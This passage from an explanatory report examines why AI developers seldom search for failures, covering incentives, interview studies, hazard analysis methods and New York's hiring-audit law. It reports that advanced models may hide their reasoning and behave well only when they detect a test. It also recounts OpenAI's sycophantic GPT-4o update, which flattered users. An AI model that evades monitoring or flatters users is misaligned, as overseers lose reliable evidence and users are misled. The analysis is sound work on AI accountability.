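Some evidence suggests that more time helps. Apollo needed more time to develop experiments. People who spent longer on Verheyden and colleagues' fairness dashboard also did better, but they chose how long to spend and may have been more careful to begin with.

Other evidence suggests that how people use their time matters more than how much they have. Everyone in the CheckList experiment had the same two hours, but people with a list of abilities to test found far more failures. The developers who discussed the room classifier had no deadline, and few of them searched proactively. They would probably have spent extra weeks on more rounds of retraining.

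Running more trials also cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. According to Mills's unnamed sources, advanced models have learned that people monitor them, and the models sometimes hide their reasoning. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, 3,000 clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

The room classifier has a simpler version of this problem. A team with 100 extra hours could examine 3,000 more photographs from the web and estimate precisely how well the model recognises stylish, well-lit rooms. In the same time, it could visit 20 blind people, collect 30 photographs from each and examine all 600. That sample is too small to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but it would quickly show whether the model can recognise a dark kitchen.

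## Who is rewarded, and who is responsible, for finding failures?

A team with spare time may not use it to look for failures, because it often gains little by finding any. The search uses the team's own budget and time now, while the benefits come later and go mostly to other people, such as users who avoid a harm and support staff who get fewer complaints. Finding a failure also creates work, because somebody has to repair the model, and it may delay the launch. It may also leave a written record that a lawyer could use against the company.

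An invented example shows how this can prevent a worthwhile search. Suppose a search costs a team $20,000 in staff time and has a 10% chance of finding a serious failure. Repairing the failure before launch would cost the team another $100,000, including the cost of the delay. If nobody finds the failure, it would cost the company $500,000 in refunds and lost customers, and cost users $1 million. A tenth of the company's loss would come out of the team's budget.

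| Whose costs and benefits count | Loss avoided if the search succeeds | Expected gain from searching, after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its users | $1,500,000 | $120,000 |
| The company | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| The team | $50,000 | −$25,000 |

If $c$ is the cost of the search, $p$ the chance that it finds a failure, $r$ the cost of the repair, $L$ the company's loss and $s$ the team's share of that loss, the search pays for the team only when

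$$p\,(sL - r) > c$$

In this example, searching would make sense for the team only if it bore more than 60% of the company's loss. Its real share may well be small. A failure can take a year to appear, and by then the developers may have changed teams. It is also hard to reward people for preventing a scandal, because when none occurs, it is hard to tell whether the developers were careful or lucky.

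### Goodwill without time or authority

Many developers do want their products to treat people well, which this calculation leaves out. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly staff responsible for making technology companies' AI products more ethical. The interviewees found product teams largely friendly and willing to help, but they usually had no authority to require a change. The product managers who controlled the time and money had launch dates to meet. One former engineer said that no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

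Ethics staff also had to prove their case with numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for strong enough evidence of real-world harm from the platform to show that the company would lose more money by leaving engagement alone than by reducing it. The intern never saw evidence that strong. The company's data systems were poorly suited to collecting it, so the product stayed as it was.

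Another interviewee thought that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets. Such a target might well get teams to run more tests, but it could also encourage the mechanical use of metrics seen in the toolkit experiments. When one ethics worker recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%.

One interviewee was a director who did not work on ethics. The director had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and said that fairness problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

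Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All worked on "responsible AI", the usual company name for preventing harm from AI systems. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, which typically measured revenue or product use. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models about to go into use.

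These employers got some searching for failures done for free, but a company that relies on volunteers has no reason to expect them to search the products that need it most. Volunteers may also stop when their official work gets busy.

Both studies mostly present the views of people who wanted more ethics work. Managers who refused their requests might have had good reasons that the interviewees did not know or mention.

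### Whose failures get tested

Even a team that decides to search cannot examine every group of users. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) studied how teams choose which groups to examine. The study included 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who worked on products such as chatbots, fraud detection and meeting summaries. Seven of the teams attended two 90-minute workshops, in which a researcher helped them design a test to compare their product's performance across groups.

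The researchers encouraged the teams to continue on their own between the workshops, which were two to six weeks apart. Some teams had other fairness work under way, but none had discussed the workshop topics again. The teams had a method and an expert to guide them, so a lack of suitable tools does not fully explain why they didn't continue. One participant said that their team had no budget for extra testing that required new data or labels.

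When choosing groups, the teams considered how severe the harm might be, but also what was easy to measure or fix. One team had quickly improved its text prediction for speakers of British English, who are unlikely to be the people it serves worst. Participants also asked how bad a failure would look in the news or on social media, which favours groups who can publicise their complaints.

Customers' wishes mattered too. In the fraud detection project, the customers were companies that run money-transfer services, and a manager on the team said the customer defined the best metric. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no say. Several companies released products first in their most valuable markets. One product manager worried that speakers of other languages would get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind.

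Some participants wanted to consider how many people a failure affects. That is reasonable, but it can give failures that affect small groups low priority. In the earlier example of 10,000 test cases, the model makes 380 errors on the majority and 120 on the small slice. A team that ranks problems by the number of errors will start with the majority, although people in the slice are about ten times as likely to get a wrong answer.

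### A requirement or an extra

A more recent interview study suggests that many teams consider fairness only when somebody asks for it. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. They sorted the participants by how they weighed fairness against performance, ease of use and deadlines:

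| Treatment of fairness | Participants (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Left out of the decision | 16 |
| Negotiable | 6 |
| A core value | 4 |

When fairness competed with new features, 16 of the 26 participants put the features first. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said there was no trade-off to make, because nobody had set a fairness requirement. Only three participants used metrics designed to measure fairness.

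Several participants put deadlines ahead of fairness, but only one named a lack of time as an obstacle to addressing it. This suggests that many of them did not see fairness as required work. Participants who treated fairness as a core value said they would extend a deadline if they needed more time to make the product fair.

The figure of 16 probably exaggerates the problem. Some participants worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where a system may make no decisions about people, so leaving fairness out may be sensible. But others worked on banking and healthcare products, where attention to fairness also depended on clients' requests. A data science manager with experience in healthcare and social services said that fairness would lose priority unless it was explicitly a product requirement.

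### The cost of raising a problem

Reporting a failure can be risky for the developer who finds it. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left that company partly because of this risk. If a serious problem appeared close to a launch, this person would be the one to discover it and would in effect have to blow the whistle, with no protection. Another interviewee said that arguing loudly for more caution was risky because the company's process had no place for it.

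Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers who found large errors in commercial facial analysis. According to *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental impact and bias of large language models. One such case can discourage people at many companies, whatever the details of the dispute.

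How an employer responds to a concern also depends on what acting on it would cost. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. The concerns covered all kinds of software, including systems without machine learning.

| What the engineer questioned | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
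| A bug | A possible error in software that simulated construction cranes | The company investigated at once and found wrong data |
| A missing feature | Virtual reality software that people could not operate with one hand | The engineer heard that nobody had asked for it |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The crane company had a strong reason to listen because several high-profile crane accidents had happened recently. The payday lender could have resolved the concern only by closing down. Engineers who were short of money or had insecure immigration status had less power to insist.

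This pattern is mildly encouraging for hazard diagnosis, since most of its tools are designed to find bugs rather than objectionable business models. But a manager can easily treat a failure that affects a small group as a missing feature. For example, if a speech recogniser does not understand a regional accent, the manager may see support for that accent as an optional extra, even if the developer considers the failure a bug.

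The survey recruited people who already had concerns, so it cannot show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that, in a different survey of 421 developers in 2024, over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would ignore an ethical problem at work. People may behave better or worse than they predict, but few have reason to exaggerate their willingness to ignore a problem.

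Outsiders who find problems can't count on a response either. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made at least one recommendation that the organisation did not carry out. The figure does not measure how much of their advice organisations ignore.

### Somebody else's job

Developers may also believe that finding failures is someone else's responsibility. Most AI products combine parts from several suppliers, and a developer can use each part without knowing much about how the others work. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants agreed that AI could do harm, but usually thought that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

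One engineer built demonstrations of machine translation from existing open-source parts. The engineer did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had made it, and did not check the translations for bias, reasoning that any engineer who used them in a product would know about the problem. In the engineer's view, the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

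That client may be the person least able to find the failure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets. Suppliers may also not realise they have created a risk. Finally, the risk may come from combining parts that work well separately, so that it appears only in use. In the translation example, bias could go unchecked because every engineer expected, in good faith, that somebody else would check for it.

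Dividing the work of finding failures makes practical sense. A researcher who invents a general way to train models more accurately cannot test it on every product that will use it, and has no data from most of them, so it would be unreasonable to expect that researcher to find every failure. But people early in the chain can pass on what they know, such as which languages they tested. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that each participant's responsibility should depend on its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, and that the organisation using the system should still bear the main responsibility.

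The same thing happens inside companies. One of Widder and Nafus's participants had no working time for responsible AI, and nobody senior had asked for any. At another company, software engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers might have given better answers. Teams often left this kind of work to contractors. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how nobody is clearly answerable for a bad outcome when several teams and levels of management share responsibility.

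Developers who work close to the people at risk do not always feel responsible for looking for harm, even when they know their products could cause it. Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023), in *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, interviewed 40 people who were developing predictive models for healthcare at 15 American organisations. The interviewees recognised that their products could harm patients, social groups and the health system, but differed widely on how responsible they themselves were for dealing with that harm.

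Nichol and colleagues conclude that developers will need substantial education. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with another 40 developers, offers some support for this. These developers had some authority to change systems for ethical reasons, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Education could help them recognise, for example, that deleting incomplete records is a decision with consequences. It would do less for a translation engineer who already knows about bias and expects the client to deal with it.

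### How OpenAI launched a model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch in unusual detail.

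The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable.

OpenAI then checked the combined model in several ways:

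| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | The launch process did not include one |

The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch. In its account, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so outsiders cannot tell who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

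The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad behaviour could reach many of them.

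Users could easily reward this failure. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences, and how much they used the model. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. A good test result was therefore weak evidence that the model was good for people, because a more flattering model would also have done well.

Responsibility for this kind of failure was unclear too. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used tests for other bad behaviour, such as making things up, more to track progress than to block launches. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. So the gap between research and practice can exist even within a company that employs the researchers.

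OpenAI had some reason to launch despite the testers' vague feeling that the model was slightly off. Such feelings must often turn out to be nothing, although OpenAI has not published how often they are justified, and it would release very little if one tester's unease could stop any launch. But someone could have asked the testers for examples and turned these into a test, for instance by giving both versions of the model 50 bad business plans and counting how many each one praised.

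OpenAI has since described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on trials, and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes would give testers' impressions a formal place in the decision. OpenAI published this account a week after the launch, which was too early to show whether it would keep these promises when a popular update was ready.

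### When finding failures pays

Companies sometimes gain by finding failures early. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees won more resources by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One participant in Widder and Nafus's study worked for a company that had cancelled a contract after the press reported a customer's unethical use of its software. The participant thought owners act when their reputation affects profits.

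Customers can have a similar effect. Several engineers in that study expected a reputation for responsible AI to help win sales. One team building a body-scanning product held sessions to imagine how users might have a bad experience, and changed the design after trials. Its members had also scanned their own bodies and talked about how it felt. The participant who described this credited trust within the team, not anything the company had done.

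The law can push a company to look for failures more directly, by increasing its losses from them or by requiring the search. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's participants mentioned privacy law or similar rules in their industry or company, which gave them a common language and fixed procedures. At the American lenders that Andrus and colleagues studied, compliance teams could send back a discriminatory model.

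Companies in the middle of a supply chain can also be held liable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) mentions a $1 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted automated calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. A company that can be fined for transmitting someone else's harmful output has a reason to check it. Problems that began with a supplier can also damage a company's reputation, as the same paper points out.

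These rewards encourage developers to look for some failures more than others. Developers have little reason to fear bad publicity when the victims, such as wrongly rejected job applicants, can hardly recognise the failure. Legal rules also direct developers' attention to the harms they specify. One of Widder and Nafus's participants, who did AI research for the military, worried more about measurable bias in weapons than about whom the customer would choose to target.

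The threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from looking for failures. Some companies in Andrus and colleagues' study feared that evidence of discrimination would be used against them, and a company with that fear may prefer not to know. A duty to test removes the option of not looking, which liability alone may make more tempting.

Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said it helped that some employers let staff take problems to senior management, held teams to their promises, or investigated possible problems internally. At a workshop the researchers ran at a machine learning conference, several groups wanted people at many levels to have the power to stop a project. In the invented example, this power would not reduce the effort the team needs to search for failures, but the team could no longer leave the failure unrepaired once somebody had found it.

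The evidence for all these rewards is mainly what participants remembered and believed. None of these studies compared how many failures similar teams found under different incentives. Companies that test more under strict regulation may also be richer or handle riskier products.

### When a company breaks up its specialist team

Employers can give the search for failures to a central team of specialists or spread the specialists among product teams. Microsoft moved towards the second arrangement when it laid off one of its AI ethics teams. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* reports that the company defended the layoffs by saying it had moved individual staff into product teams.

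There is a good case for having specialists work in the product team every day, where they can raise problems early and know the product better than a visitor does. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had much better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a major change would delay the launch.

But such a specialist may also report to the manager whose launch the problem would delay. A central team doesn't suffer from the delay, so it can be more independent, though it may lack the authority to insist on a fix. The lenders' compliance teams had both independence and authority.

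Any reorganisation also makes work harder for ethics staff without formal power, because they depend on personal contacts and lose them when colleagues move. The intern who had to prove that engagement caused harm had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the failures in Microsoft's products before and after the layoffs. Nahar and colleagues' later survey of Microsoft staff shows that testing continued. But without matching figures from earlier years, the survey cannot show whether the specialists found more failures in their new teams or the company lost some of the people who used to look for them.

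## What has been tried to close the gap, and with what result?

Researchers, companies and lawmakers have tried several remedies, which address different causes of the gap:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis from safety engineering | Developers wait for failures to appear, or lack the data to find them |
| A language model that helps with the analysis | Teams lack time and expertise |
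| Checklists, prompts and impact assessment templates | Developers do not think of possible harms while they work |
| Legal duties to test | Employers gain little by looking for failures |

Most studies of these remedies recorded only whether people liked them. The CheckList experiment is a rare exception, as it counted the failures people found with and without a list of abilities to test. People may like a method without finding more failures with it, and they may stop using a method that does find more failures once the researchers leave.

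### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Engineers have used Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. A team lists everything that a system or process has to do, then works out how each step could go wrong. It scores every possible failure from 1 to 10 on the severity of the effect ($S$), how likely the cause is to occur ($O$), and how hard the failure is to detect ($D$). The product is the risk priority number:

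$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The team deals with the highest numbers first. These are invented scores for the welfare system that deletes incomplete records:

| Step | Possible failure | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | Most recent immigrants disappear from it | 9 | 6 | 9 | 486 |
| Send decisions | A letter goes to an old address | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |

The first failure is hard to detect because the developer cleans the test data in the same way. If the team compared the deleted records with the ones it kept, $D$ might fall to 2 and the risk priority number to 108.

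*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the detection scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures a team is most likely to detect. Taken literally, this would prioritize easily detected failures, so the example follows the usual convention.

The single number can mislead. A catastrophe that is very unlikely but impossible to detect scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, the same as a moderate nuisance that scores 5 × 5 × 4.

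### System Theoretic Process Analysis

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method, which engineers have used in aviation and in NASA's space programme. It starts from the harm and works backwards, and it covers the people around a system as well as the software. Suppose the welfare office has a caseworker who approves or overrules the model's recommendations:

| What the team does | Welfare example |
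|---|---|
| Lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them | Entitled people lose their income if the office acts on a wrong recommendation |
| Draws who controls what, and what feedback they get | The model recommends, the caseworker decides, and applicants can appeal |
| Asks what happens if each action is missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon | The caseworker does not overrule a wrong refusal, or does so after the applicant has been evicted |
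| Works out why this could happen | The caseworker has three minutes per case and never hears the results of appeals |

Here the team could give caseworkers more time and tell them how appeals turn out. A more accurate model would make fewer wrong recommendations, but caseworkers would still miss the ones that remained.

A team can start either method before it has a model, test data or users, which avoids some of the data problems that stop people from using fairness toolkits. However, the team has to know a good deal about where and how people will use the product. Rismani and colleagues point out that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. For example, FMEA might make gender-guessing software slightly safer without addressing the objection to guessing people's gender at all.

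### What practitioners think of these methods

Few AI teams seem to use formal hazard analysis. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight of the 37 people they invited, including a safety lead at a self-driving car company and a university teacher. Only one described a formal process that their company used and tracked. Interviewees said formal methods are used mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, which must comply with standards.

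One interviewee developed a new method and tried it at a company. The company appreciated the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. The teacher taught students a related method, fault tree analysis, and saw no sign that they used it in their later work. Another interviewee's company knew about specialised software for hazard analysis but would not pay for it, so the team tracked hazards in spreadsheets.

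One company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later occurred. This gave staff a reason to report risks, but it rewarded them only if nobody prevented the failure. A bonus for reporting hazards that the company then fixes would avoid that problem.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies about FMEA and STPA. They introduced each method in about five minutes and then discussed it for ten minutes. The example for FMEA was a car tyre, and the example for STPA was a surgical technique. Participants strongly agreed that the methods would give their work a useful structure. Many liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose.

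Participants also foresaw difficulties with the methods. A large model has no separate parts that a team can list and check one by one, and a general-purpose model has no single setting to analyse. Likelihood is also hard to score, and one research scientist said that with some harms "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before they tried it.

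The study could not provide that evidence, because nobody carried out a full analysis or counted the hazards it revealed. The participants were also unusually receptive, since all of them specialised in the social and ethical risks of machine learning and only two were engineers. Their approval shows that the methods make sense to people who already look for harm, but not that a product team would adopt them.

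### Using a language model to draw up the list

If the main obstacles are a lack of time and expertise, a language model might reduce them. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help with a modified STPA of a simple product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| People and organisations with an interest in the product | 20 |
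| Losses they could suffer | 145 |
| Hazards that could lead to those losses | 1,159 |
| Hazards after merging similar ones | 50 |

The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without such a systematic analysis. One such hazard was that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

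Reading the list takes much more effort than producing it. A developer would need almost 39 hours to consider 1,159 hazards at two minutes each, but less than two hours for 50. Merging hazards is therefore essential, but a careless merge could hide a serious hazard inside a trivial one.

The developer also has to decide which hazards matter. For their demonstration, Hong and colleagues chose poor personalisation, the lack of a way to monitor the system, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not pursue the dangerous trails, although that hazard could kill someone. They meant their choice only to illustrate the method, but a product team with limited time could easily make a similar one.

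The later steps did improve the design. Hong and colleagues had planned a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, then realised nothing ensured that anyone would look at it. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

The researchers demonstrated this themselves and did not test whether other developers would find more hazards this way, or whether a safety engineer would have found important ones that the model missed. Newer language models can probably produce better lists than GPT-4o, but a developer still has to read the lists and act on them.

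### A hazard analysis of two recruitment processes

Broccia, Lelii and colleagues describe the most realistic trial, from August 2026, in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*. They adapted an older safety method to look for unfairness in whole processes, including decisions that involve no AI. They tried it on recruitment at an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a Swiss university school with about 150.

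The researchers first interviewed human resources staff, one person at the manufacturer and two at the school. They drew a diagram of each recruitment process and had the staff check it. Two researchers then marked possible hazards on separate copies before comparing notes.

| | Manufacturer | School |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by both researchers | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards found by only one | 8 | 8 |
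| Total | 15 | 14 |

Some hazards were familiar, such as tired reviewers judging later applications differently. One of the less obvious hazards was that candidates might gain an unfair advantage by preparing with the same language model the school used to write interview questions.

The small overlap between the two researchers is a warning against relying on one analyst. At the manufacturer, one of them found nine of the 15 hazards and the other found 13. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. If two people search independently and find $a$ and $b$ hazards, of which $m$ are the same, the total is about

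$$\frac{a \times b}{m}$$

For the manufacturer this is 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17, and for the school it is 9 × 11 / 6, also about 17. By this estimate, they missed two or three hazards at each organisation. The true number is probably higher, because people who know the same method tend to overlook the same things.

At least one hazard on the lists was not real. The researchers thought nobody at the school was responsible for checking that recruitment followed the proper procedure, but a manager there explained that this was her job. The school's staff also named a hazard that the researchers had missed in the informal arrangements outside the official process.

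The staff liked the analysis. The manufacturer's director said it had raised topics she needed to think about, and she thought most of the proposed changes were feasible. She agreed that the layout of a CV could influence reviewers but rejected a standard application form because it would feel like "policing in the first encounter".

This is better evidence than first impressions, because people who knew the process confirmed that most of the hazards were realistic. But the researchers did nearly all the analysis, and one of them had led the development of the method. Broccia and colleagues did not compare the method with an ordinary discussion among the same staff, which might have raised many of the same points. They also did not check whether either organisation changed its recruitment or repeated the analysis later.

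### Checklists, prompts and templates

Lighter forms of help, such as checklists, are easier to fit into a working day. In 2020, Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. The practitioners thought a checklist could make occasional efforts routine and support people already pushing for fairness, as long as it suited how their teams worked.

The checklist has teams imagine possible harms at the start of a project but, as Martelaro and colleagues point out, includes no method for doing so. This may be a serious omission, because people in the experiments with fairness toolkits and explanations often failed to think of a problem until somebody suggested it. Some researchers have designed card games to help teams imagine harms, which also make it easier to include colleagues who are not engineers. One person interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues said that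 a designer was usually left out of such conversations "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

Farsight, a tool that Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues published in 2024, makes suggestions while a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about similar products that went wrong, along with possible uses, affected people and harms. The developer can edit these suggestions. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying possible harms on their own after using Farsight. They also found it more useful than existing resources.

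That result is evidence of more than satisfaction, because the participants got better at the task. But imagining a harm is only the start of hazard diagnosis. A developer who imagines that a chatbot might give an older user bad medical advice still has to test whether it does. The study also could not show whether people would keep reading the suggestions after months of seeing them.

An impact assessment template is a form that asks a team to describe a system's purpose, the people it affects and the harms it could cause. Microsoft published one in 2022. Hong and colleagues say that templates and brainstorming tools work well for harms tied to a system's overall purpose, but miss problems in the details of how its parts work together. A welfare office that fills in a template might well list "wrongful refusal" without noticing that its caseworkers never hear about appeals.

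Evidence about such tools is generally weak. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) cites a 2024 review by Berman, Goyal and Madaio, which found that researchers often test whether responsible AI tools are easy to use instead of whether they achieve their purpose.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Unlike a checklist, which teams can ignore, a law is binding. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects candidates for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such software only if someone has audited it for bias and they have given the required notices, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

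Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to repeat the audit every year and the employer to publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for a group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

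For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer:

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An audit was therefore available from about 5% of the employers. This does not mean that the other 95% broke the law. An employer without a visible audit may

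- not use a hiring tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and keep it secret;
- send its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are lawful and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not.

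The published audits looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below this level, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and did not publish it. One employer in New York took down an audit that had low ratios for two groups.

Such an employer may be making a rational choice. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and lawyers may consider that a smaller risk than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. The law, which was meant to encourage employers to look for bias, also gives those who find it a reason not to disclose it.

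### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts if any of them is low.

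Many of the results were unreliable. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and a few audits lacked it for most applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. In general, if the tool selected $s$ of $n$ known members of a group and $x$ people have no label, the group's true selection rate is somewhere between

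$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the unlabelled applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the labelled ones.

In 16% of the reports, auditors used artificial test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

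Employers often did not keep up the audits either. The researchers found 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, which would have ended their duty to audit them.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that New York State's Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its information line went to the wrong place.

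The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, by an IT supplier, reports that the city received two complaints in two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. Applicants cannot complain about software they do not know about, and according to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

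The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, says that the department now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner. These changes apply to the department's work in general, and more inspections would not fix an audit based on random numbers.

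### Europe's testing duties

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to test them before release. Providers will have to choose suitable measures and thresholds in advance, so that they cannot pick a favourable test afterwards. As of December 2026, nobody can measure the effect of these duties because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or later.

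The Act places the main duty on the company that supplies the system, which can examine and change the model, while New York's law applies to employers, who mostly rent their tools. But New York requires an independent auditor, and most providers of high-risk systems in Europe will check their own compliance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's obligations for these systems as mainly self-regulatory. A provider that wants to avoid bad news will have some of the same opportunities to do so as an employer in New York.

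### Do checklists and mandates only produce paperwork?

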